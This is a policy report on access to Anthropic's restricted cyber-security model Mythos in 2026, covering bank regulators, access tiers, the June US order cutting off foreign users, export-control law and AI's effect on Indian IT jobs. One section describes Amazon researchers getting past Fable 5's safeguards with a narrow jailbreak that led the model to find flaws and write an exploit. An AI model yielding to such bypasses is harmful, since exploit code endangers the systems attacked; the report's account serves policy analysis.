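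Regulation Asia's *India Bars Banks from Using Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Security Fears* reports that India also barred its banks from using Mythos because of security worries. A regulator could reasonably want one supervised test while forbidding dozens of banks to send their code to a foreign company, so the ban does not necessarily contradict the payments body's request. The Indian organisations that Business Today lists for June fit that reading, as they are CERT-In, the government's cyber emergency team, and Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services, two technology companies that sell software banks run on.

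German bankers disagreed about who should have access to Mythos. Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, called on 21 April for all institutions to have it, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. Christian Sewing, who runs Deutsche Bank, said that everyone was trying to get the model but that it was right to limit access for now. Nagel has the better case on competition, and some banks without access had similar worries about JPMorgan. Sewing is more convincing on misuse, because each additional user adds an account that an attacker could steal.

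Britain, unlike the others, had its own test results. On 15 April, a day before Anthropic made its promise to British banks, two ministers wrote to the country's business leaders about the threat, though Sims and colleagues took the letter to be addressed to Anthropic. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), said that AI could now do work that had required rare expertise. It cited AISI's finding that the model was "substantially more capable" at attack than any it had tested before, as Digital Watch's *AI-driven cyber threats prompt UK warning to businesses* recounts. A week later the communications regulator Ofcom, writing to operators of essential services about the same tests, called the model "incrementally more capable". "Substantially" fits the results on The Last Ones better. The tests allowed the British government to tell companies how dangerous the model was before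 most of them had any prospect of using it.

Other regulators could only warn banks. South Korea's financial supervisor met banks' security officers in April, and its Japanese counterpart planned a similar meeting. Canada's banking regulator was still warning in July that lenders would have less time to find and fix flaws, according to The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

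Governments could also seek access to OpenAI's rival programme, which was still being built. In April, OpenAI briefed the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, on its own cyber model, as Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported. In late May it admitted Japan and South Korea to a scheme for governments that already included the United States and Canada, though South Korean agencies still needed individual approval. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, told DigitalToday and other reporters in Seoul that OpenAI had the computing capacity to serve more users than Glasswing. The competition probably shortened the wait for some countries, though both companies are under US jurisdiction.

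### Why a few weeks can matter

A flaw stops being dangerous only at the end of a fairly long process:

1. Someone finds the flaw and checks that it is real.
2. They report it to the people who maintain the software.
3. The maintainers write a patch, test it and release it.
4. Every organisation that runs the software installs the patch, often after testing it on its own systems.

Attackers have a shorter route. They only need to find the same flaw and write an exploit, and they can start at any time. Even the release of a patch helps them, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was.

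In a hypothetical example, two banks each need ten weeks to scan their systems and install patches. Bank A gets the model in week 0 and finishes in week 10. Bank B gets it in week 8 and finishes in week 18. If attackers get an equally good model in week 14, they have four weeks to use it against Bank B before the patches are in place, and none against Bank A. If they get it in week 30, Bank B has lost nothing by waiting. The order of access therefore matters only if attackers get an equally good model before the last defenders have finished patching.

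On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. That would give organisations with access from the April launch a head start of roughly eight to fourteen months, ending between December 2026 and June 2027. An organisation that gained access on 2 June had lost two of those months, or between a seventh and a quarter of the head start. One that had to wait until October, when Anthropic opened applications more widely, had lost six months, or between about two-fifths and three-quarters. Spy agencies with good models of their own, or criminals with a stolen account, would not have needed to wait for other companies to catch up.

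### How far other people's repairs help

Early users also repaired software that everyone else runs. The flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux that Anthropic described in April already had patches, and a bank in Mumbai that updates its Linux servers gets the same fixes as JPMorgan. For operating systems and browsers, who has the model matters much less than whether someone competent is using it on the right code. An American company with a billion foreign users has a strong incentive to do that.

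A shortage of people to fix flaws would also have limited the benefit of more access. By 22 May the programme had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects by that date, of which 97, or 6%, had a confirmed patch. In the example above, if Bank B already had eight weeks of known flaws to fix, getting the model earlier would only have added to its backlog.

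This is a strong reason to doubt that access was the main problem for an organisation with old systems and few engineers. It is a weaker reason for a well-run bank or ministry, which could have disconnected a vulnerable server from the internet or monitored it more closely even without a patch, had it known about the flaw. Outsiders couldn't do that, because Anthropic kept unpatched flaws secret and published only a cryptographic hash of each, a digital fingerprint that can later prove what Anthropic knew without revealing it now. Secrecy was right, because attackers could have used a public list. But for the other 94% of those flaws, it left Glasswing members better placed to protect themselves than anyone outside the group.

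Repairs were also slow in large part because of who maintained the code. Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic sold to businesses and that runs on an ordinary public model, had helped to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. Companies that scan their own code can tell their engineers to fix it, while many open-source projects rely on volunteers, which probably explains most of the difference. A bank outside Glasswing could therefore have made progress with a weaker tool. But three security bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and OWASP, jointly warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who find and use flaws faster than defenders can patch them, CyberScoop reported.

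### Code that nobody else will fix

Repairs to shared software don't fix code that only one organisation has, which may include a bank's ledger, a tax ministry's assessment system or the software that connects a hospital's old database to a new booking site. Google and the Linux Foundation cannot scan code they have never seen. Attackers may not have the source code either, but they can probe the running system from outside, and a capable model makes that easier.

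Banks' core software is also typically old, complex and badly prepared for modern attacks, as Südostschweiz's *KI-Modelle wie Anthropics Mythos werden für Schweizer Banken zum Problem* (2026) notes about Switzerland. Some banks buy this software from a specialist supplier, so giving that supplier access to Mythos helps all its customers. That is the best argument for admitting companies like Infosys ahead of individual banks. But the supplier's access doesn't help with the parts that a bank wrote itself or has changed over thirty years.

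Anthropic narrowed this gap on 21 August, when it let customers on its large-business plan run Claude Security with Mythos 5 on code they own (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model their own instructions, so they can't ask it for an exploit. This meant a foreign bank could have the model check its code without belonging to Glasswing, but only if it let an American company's system read that code. For a bank that is a commercial decision, but it may be unacceptable to a defence or interior ministry.

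### Who can use the restricted models in December 2026

Anthropic released the current version, Mythos 5.2, in November. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, but has different safeguards. Fable 5.2 blocks or limits risky cyber work, and many of those blocks do not apply to approved users of Mythos 5.2. In April no version of the best model was on sale, so an ordinary customer in France or India is now much better off. Anthropic lets all its customers use its public models to review code and patch known flaws. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (chunks of text) of input and $40 per million of output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, about a third of the $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

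Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides applicants into three tiers. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two-day target |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two-week target, currently slower |
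| Anthropic: Specialized Access | High-risk tests of power grids, interbank transfers and similar systems | Organisations, up to 25 users | Jointly with the US government, no target |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Much the same defensive work | Organisations, governments and individuals | Case by case |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised testing | Organisations | Case by case |

Under OpenAI's published terms, Blue users get no relaxed safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that solved AISI's hardest network. They need Red access for that, and a further, separate approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also warns customers that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

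Neither company's terms list eligible countries, so a foreign applicant can't look up whether it qualifies. Under the October version of its terms, Anthropic can refuse an applicant because of the legal environment it operates in, the risk that someone will divert the capability, or the risk that someone will compel the applicant to share it. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A Dutch hospital group should have little trouble, but a French supplier to the armed forces might, as might a company in any country whose government can order firms to hand over technology.

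Anthropic recommends Defense Access for most operators of essential services because it comes quickly and needs no US government approval. The US government takes part only at the top tier, which is meant for systems like the one run by India's payments body. That body asked for the model in April. To run the most dangerous tests on its own network, it would have to go through a review that involves a foreign government and has no deadline. Existing Glasswing members move into the top tier without a new review for current models, so early members keep an advantage. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit more American and foreign organisations.

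Smaller organisations often leave this work to an outside security firm, but both companies restrict how such firms can use their tools for clients. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users from extending their access to customers and refers security firms to a separate partner programme. Anthropic lets a security firm use Mythos 5.2 on a client's systems only after approving that particular service, and the client may see only the finished results. OpenAI has said it intends to extend its supported access for poorly funded defenders, such as local governments and community banks, from the United States to partner countries.

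By default, approved users of Mythos 5.2 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so it can look for misuse. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can limit or withdraw their access at its sole discretion.

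## June 2026: the United States withdraws two models from foreign users

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. They came back on 1 July. The US government had never used export controls to stop people from using an AI model. The order treated British, French and Japanese users the same as Chinese ones.

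### From release to restoration

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Fable 5: the general public. Mythos 5: a few members of Project Glasswing |
| 12 June | Commerce sent its order and Anthropic complied | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted a list of organisations | Mythos 5: more than 100 US institutions. Fable 5: no customers |
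| 30 June | Commerce lifted the order | No change until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | Fable 5: the general public. Mythos 5: US institutions, and foreign Glasswing members at dates Anthropic did not give |

The two products share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on a Friday, which was 11:21pm in Paris and 6:21am on Saturday in Tokyo. It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond (New Statesman, 2026).

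Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the partial exemption two weeks later. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the exemption covered organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. A French engineer at a listed American company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a French company could not. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in his letter, and people close to the talks could not say when that model would return.

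When Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on its own services first. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, as many large companies do, had to wait a little longer. Foreign members of Glasswing also had to wait longer than American members for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still negotiating their access with the government on 30 June.

### What users abroad lost and what kept working

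All of Anthropic's other models, the best of which was Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available everywhere. A company in Lyon that had moved its work to Fable 5 on the Tuesday could move it back on the Saturday. The New Statesman judged the disruption minimal because customers had these alternatives and Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days. It said that if the same order applied to a model that banks and government services had already built into their systems, the result would be like a long outage at a cloud company.

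It is less clear whether foreign Glasswing members that already had Mythos Preview, the older model, lost that too. The order named only the two new models, so Anthropic could lawfully have kept Mythos Preview available to them. According to heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, several companies told Bloomberg that they still had it, but only Cisco and the security firm Dragos, both American, officially confirmed this.

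The evidence about foreign members is contradictory. heise also cites a Bloomberg report that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. But The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* describes ENISA as still discussing an offer of access when the order came, which would mean it had no access to lose. The Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026) records a reporter telling the minister in Tokyo on 16 June, four days after the cut-off, that the Japanese government and some financial institutions were "currently" able to use Mythos. If the reporter was right, the Japanese users must have been on the Preview. That seems the most likely explanation for most foreign members too, though no foreign organisation has confirmed it on the record.

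### The government's reasons

A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, triggered the order. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Semafor reports that Amazon and other companies warned the government that criminals or spies could misuse the technique. The formal ground for the order was the risk that the models would reach military or intelligence users in countries of concern. US officials were separately worried that a Glasswing partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China.

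This case is stronger than many critics allowed. In April Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell, and only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from a more capable successor. If a competent company reports a way through those safeguards three days after release, officials who can't yet tell how serious it is have a reason to stop access first and investigate afterwards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus making the same point more harshly. He wrote that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", you should expect a government to believe you.

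### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons for the withdrawal. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It described this as a narrow "jailbreak", a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and said that thousands of hours of testing before release had not produced a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of attacks. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a new model, because none knows how to prevent them all.

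Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could also write the one demonstration exploit.

Anthropic has the stronger case on the public facts, but nearly all of those facts come from Anthropic. Amazon's report is still secret. Heise reported that one outside researcher, who claims to have read it, agreed that the technique was not a jailbreak and that the order was disproportionate. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Yet the company trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Either the safeguards had a flaw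 worth fixing, or Anthropic accepted a worse product to get it back on sale.

Anthropic's second objection was to the procedure. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a transparent process. The letter of 12 June gave no details of the security concern, and officials described the evidence only verbally.

The order was also poorly matched to the risk. Read literally, it would still have let any American use the bypass, as well as a foreign attacker with a stolen American account. Commerce may have used the tool it had. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves officials to improvise with export controls and similar powers. He also reports a suspicion that the order continued the administration's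 quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The treatment of OpenAI two weeks later suggests that the quarrel was not the whole explanation.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce issued the order as an "is-informed" letter. In such a letter, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The company may still apply for the licence, but in practice it has to stop those transactions at once. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that Commerce threatened criminal and civil penalties in this letter.

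According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about named customers in China. The letters often came before a public rule. The June letter was new in its breadth because it covered every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick cited two provisions:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, at section 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
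- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second provision some factual basis. But it finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for foreign users regardless of who they are or which country they are from.

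A more basic question is whether a foreigner's use of a model is an export at all, since the weights stay on the provider's machines. BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export as long as the customer received no underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since, and BIS still had them on its website in June.

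American law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in California, it has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this rule doesn't help Commerce either, because it requires a "release" of the technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Technology might be released to a foreign Anthropic engineer who handles the weights, but probably not to a customer who types a question.

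Commerce's most promising reply is that access looks more like a transfer if much of a model can be reproduced by distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to it and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a compiled program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs. The comparison is useful but understates the difference in practice. Working back from a compiled program is slow, whereas the French AI and Digital Council thinks that Chinese laboratories almost certainly used distillation to close much of their gap with American ones. Even so, the risk of distillation would justify limits on bulk use by suspect accounts, but a French hospital asking a few hundred questions a day poses little of that risk.

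Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has also suggested that each answer from a model might itself be controlled technology if it helped someone develop a controlled item. This avoids the problem of showing a release, since the user receives the answer. But the June order covered whole models and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help anyone make.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks that authority today. Legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already has, so the bill is weaker evidence than the three opinions.

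On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a start-up that builds litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute, and asked the court to strike down the order. A week later the order was no longer in force, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reproduces a comment by Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, who complained that an agency could still shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on whether access is an export, so Commerce can claim again that it is.

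### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". It had shown the government the model in advance and limited the release at the government's request. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and expected to offer the model more widely within weeks.

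For foreign buyers, the practical result was similar to that of the Anthropic order, because only approved organisations could get the newest model. But OpenAI had agreed to a request, so there was no licence requirement for a customer to challenge. GPT-5.6 had not been on sale, so nobody lost a service they were using. The delay also applied to most Americans.

The request followed an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary system for companies to work with the government before releasing frontier models. The French AI and Digital Council says the system invites companies to give the government access to their models for 30 days before public release. Semafor interpreted the month's events as the start of a regime in which Washington controls the release of frontier models. That fairly describes June, but because the system is voluntary, it depends on companies continuing to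 agree.

### How allied governments responded

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were off. Emmanuel Macron, the host, called for better regulation of frontier models to keep them away from authoritarian regimes and attackers, but added that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies", according to the official English transcript, G7 Information Centre's *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026). In answers to reporters, he called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the danger but described its response as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026).

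He also appealed to American interests, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment. Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reports that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models for cyber defence. Macron told the press that ministers would meet in September to finalise work on a platform for cooperation and common standards. The leaders left Evian with a plan for further talks, which gave no country a right to any model.

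Roland Lescure, the French economy minister, told parliament that the order was a "coup de tonnerre", a thunderclap, and predicted that it would backfire on the United States. The government also added €650 million to its France 2030 investment plan for research, infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about that much on compute every week. Lescure also told deputies that a French company, ChapsVision, would replace the American firm Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. Replacing Palantir is easier than catching up with frontier models, because a French substitute already exists.

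The most thorough official analysis is *Dependance Day ?* (2026), a note by the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, which advises the French government on AI and digital policy. It treats the order as the "kill switch" that Europeans had long talked about. The Council thinks a broad, lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software or cloud hosting is unlikely, but it cites two earlier, narrower cut-offs. Adobe suspended services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. Both cases involved sanctions on a particular government or person, whereas in June the United States cut off allies' citizens without accusing them of anything.

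The French AI and Digital Council also warns that a common remedy, keeping data and computers on French soil, would not prevent an American provider from cutting the service, though it may give Paris something to bargain with. The Council would rather see European governments and large companies commit to buying European products, and some of Europe's public computing power go to frontier research. Its English summary, *Dependence Day?* (2026), raises the concern that AI is turning from a mass-market product into "a scarce resource". The restricted Mythos models support that concern, although the public version, Fable 5, quickly returned to general sale.

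Britain sought an exemption, but Washington refused, The Next Web reported. No foreign government had done more to help make the models safe. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both before release and worked with the US government on Fable 5's safeguards, but its early access did not entitle British companies to use the models. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister cited that access, along with £1.6 billion of investment in British AI companies and hardware, as proof that Britain was no bystander, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

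Japan's public response was much calmer. At Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama's press conference on 16 June, a reporter asking about Mythos cited a post in which she had described the understanding between the Japanese and American finance ministries as unchanged. Japan had got its place in the queue through that relationship, so the government had good reason not to risk it in a public quarrel.

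India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a guest at the summit and took part in the session on AI. In his closing statement, Macron mentioned him in connection with AI only for joining a plan to protect children online. Several large Indian organisations had reportedly been admitted to Glasswing ten days before the order, so India had as much at stake as most G7 members.

Competitors moved faster than governments. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes three companies' and governments' actions as responses to the order. The Chinese company Z.ai released a new open-weight model the day after the order, and the city government of Rio de Janeiro released one the day after that. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". Training a model takes longer than a day or two, so the order can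 have changed only the timing and the sales pitch, but American companies had no good answer to that pitch.

### What powers the United States still has

Lifting the order removed a licence requirement from two models. It changed nothing in the law that Lutnick had used.

| Instrument | What it allows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Commerce can require a licence from one company, in private and with immediate effect | Used in June 2026; no court has ruled on its use for AI access |
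| Published export control | BIS could require licences for every model above a technical threshold | Suggested by Mayer Brown as a more orderly option |
| Executive order of 2 June | Government tests before release, if the company agrees | Voluntary |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS would gain explicit authority over remote use | Before Congress at the end of June |
| Joint review of applicants | The US government takes part in approving users of Anthropic's least restricted tier | In Anthropic's current terms |

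As the dispute ended, Anthropic also promised to give designated government partners earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities, let them test the safeguards before a broad release, and tell them promptly about serious jailbreaks. These commitments should make another surprise less likely, since officials will see these models before the public does. They also give the US government more opportunities to ask for a delay, without giving foreign governments any say.

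### Whether it will happen again

The case for treating June as an aberration is fairly good. The order lasted eighteen days. It contradicted the administration's policy of getting allies to build on American technology, and its decision in May 2025 to drop a Biden-era rule that would have controlled exports of model weights. It also hurt Americans. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that foreign-born people make up as much as 70% of technical staff at the leading American laboratories, although not all of them are legally foreign nationals. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, had just filed confidentially to go public, and investors had reason to dislike a product that could suddenly be withdrawn.

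Others expect the United States to cut off foreign access again. Froman compares American control of frontier models to China's control of magnets, a chokepoint that a state can open or close at will. James Lewis of CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, predicts "more false alarms" because he thinks American debate exaggerates the danger of AI. Lewis goes too far in treating the cyber threat as imaginary, given the British test results and the attacks seen since September. But if the threat is real and growing, officials will have more reasons to act, so more alarms are still to be expected, and some of them will be true. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement between the company and the administration "a fragile truce".

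An exact repeat seems unlikely. Withdrawing a popular product worldwide hurt everyone involved, and the GPT-5.6 release gave the government a less damaging way to get much of what it wanted. Middle powers will probably face longer waits for new models more often than sudden withdrawals of old ones. A wait of some weeks hardly matters for translation or accounting, but it can matter for cyber defence.

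One reason for optimism may also be temporary. Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not check nationality in an evening, and their complaints, unlike Britain's, came from people the administration answers to. By 26 June Commerce had worked around the problem by listing approved American organisations and restoring their access while everyone else waited. If a future order starts with such a list, the largest American customers will keep their access and have much less reason to object, while foreign customers may by then have spent a year building on the model.

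## India: software exports, jobs and payments to foreign AI companies

India earned more than $200 billion in the year to March 2026 by selling software and back-office work to foreign clients. That was about half of its income from services exports. AI can now do part of this work. Most of the clients and the best AI models are American, so India may earn less from American customers while paying more to American AI companies.

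### The size of the industry

India's five largest IT services companies, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra, build and maintain software for foreign businesses. Other Indian firms run call centres or do accounting for foreign companies. Multinationals also own offices in India, known as global capability centres, that do these kinds of work for the parent company.

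Nasscom, the industry association, estimates the tech industry's total revenue at $315 billion for the year to March 2026, including $149 billion from IT services and $59 billion from back-office work (*India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling*, 2026). It estimates that the industry employs 5.95 million people, up from 5.82 million, according to Outlook Business.

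India's software exports are commonly measured in three ways. India's central bank, the RBI, publishes a balance-of-payments figure and a separate survey of exporters. *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (Business Standard, 2026) uses the balance-of-payments figure, and *India's IT software exports rise 9.5 pc to cross $239 bn* (IANS, 2026) summarises the survey. The third measure is Nasscom's own estimate, and Business Standard reported the growth rate.

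| Measure, year to March 2026 | Exports | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| RBI balance of payments | $203.7bn | 12.8% |
| RBI survey of exporters | $221.4bn | 8.2% |
| Nasscom, February estimate | $246bn | 5.6% |

Exports grew on all three measures, but the growth rates differ so much that they could easily hide a modest loss of work to AI. The first figure, which is the easiest to compare with the rest of India's trade, is about 48% of the $421.3 billion in services exports that the commerce ministry reports, according to Open's *India’s Services Sector Drives Record $863.1 Billion Exports in FY26*.

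According to the RBI survey, the United States buys 54.1% of the work and the United Kingdom 15.4%, and Indian firms do 91.7% of it away from the client's premises.

### Why selling hours is risky

Much of the industry charges for staff time, so if AI lets an engineer finish ten hours' work in six, the client's bill falls by 40% unless the company raises its hourly rate or finds more work. Under a fixed-price contract the company keeps the saving at first, but the client will probably ask for a lower price at renewal, and a competitor with the same AI tools can offer one.

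A company that sells a finished product is at less risk, because customers pay for the product no matter how few programmers wrote it. But software products bring in only $23 billion of the Indian industry's $315 billion in revenue.

*AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indian software industry with nearly five million developers, many of whom do standardised, repeatable tasks. Companies have traditionally hired large numbers of graduates for these tasks, which generative AI does well.

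### Hiring and prices since 2025

In 2025, TCS decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people, its largest layoff ever, but it has since added staff for three quarters in a row. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that the five largest IT companies added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. Most of that increase is because TCS's layoffs lowered the 2025 figure. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsight expects fewer than 40,000 net additions for the full year, at companies that together employ over a million people, and calls that the lowest in a decade.

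India's large IT companies are still hiring graduates. TCS expects to hire 25,000 this year and Infosys 20,000. Wipro had hired only 1,000 by October but hopes to reach last year's 7,500. However, Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, said in February that campus hiring had fallen across the industry.

People with five to twelve years' experience may be worse off. Neeti Sharma, who runs the staffing company TeamLease Digital, says companies are laying off more of them than they replace, particularly in software maintenance, manual testing and routine support. Hiring of AI, cloud and security specialists is growing by about 16% a year, but Sharma doubts that many of those laid off have the skills for these jobs.

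Changes in prices are harder to track because contracts are private. BNP Paribas analysed the latest results of 15 Indian companies and found that clients were demanding a share of the productivity gains, and that this was shrinking the companies' older business, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). The bank gave no figure for the average price cut. Infosys has lowered its revenue growth forecast for the year ending March 2027 to 1–2%, according to IANS's *Infosys posts flat PAT at Rs 7,823 crore* (2026).

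None of this proves that AI is the cause. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) attributes the weakness to economic uncertainty and geopolitical instability as well as AI.

### Separating AI from weak demand

Hiring for office jobs began to weaken in many countries around the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but American interest rates had already been rising for months. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Iscenko and Millet which found that job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI started falling before ChatGPT, around the time rates began to rise. Any study that only compares hiring before and after ChatGPT will therefore tend to attribute some of the effect of interest rates to AI.

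The World Bank's study of South Asian job postings cannot clearly separate the effect of AI from that of weaker foreign demand. World Bank (2025) reports that listings for the most exposed and replaceable jobs fell by about 20% relative to other occupations. *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*, also from the World Bank, reports that demand for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to machine operators. Postings for lawyers and architects, whose work AI can affect but not easily replace, did not fall in this way. This difference is consistent with an AI effect, but a slowdown in American spending could have produced much the same pattern, because call centres and software firms in South Asia depend on foreign customers while lawyers and architects mostly serve local ones.

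*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing firms within the Indian industry. It follows 13 listed firms from 2010 to 2025 and scores each by how much of its business AI could do. Among the more exposed firms, annual net hiring fell from 8.3% of staff to 3.1% after 2022, while engineering and research firms with low exposure stayed near 7.7%. The estimate for the whole sample is imprecise, but it is larger and statistically significant with only the better-quality data. The sample is very small, and the exposed firms may also have lost more business when foreign clients cut spending.

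Mishra and colleagues surveyed 651 respondents at IT firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026, and found a modest slowdown in hiring, mainly at entry level, with no sign of mass job losses. Demand grew fastest in some of the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. About 44% of respondents expected no major change in employment, 28% expected growth and 27% a decline. Mishra and colleagues mostly asked whether things had gone up or down, not by how much, and managers may not know how much of a change is due to AI. OpenAI supported the study and helped to conceive it, which is a reason for some caution. However, IANS's *India’s IT sector successfully navigates GenAI transition* reported that Mishra and colleagues wrote that AI alone could not explain the slowdown.

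*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) is the best attempt to isolate AI's effect. It studies GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational companies that already used GitHub to manage their code. Each company had a contract review whose date was set before Copilot for businesses existed, and companies were more likely to buy Copilot when their review came round. When a company bought Copilot therefore depended partly on its review date, not just on how its business was doing. This let Raymond and Dillon compare companies whose reviews had happened with similar companies still waiting for theirs.

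A year after a review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. Raymond and Dillon estimate that quarterly technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 people to 39, at companies that bought Copilot because of the review. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. Layoffs and departures did not rise, and technical headcount did not change within the year.

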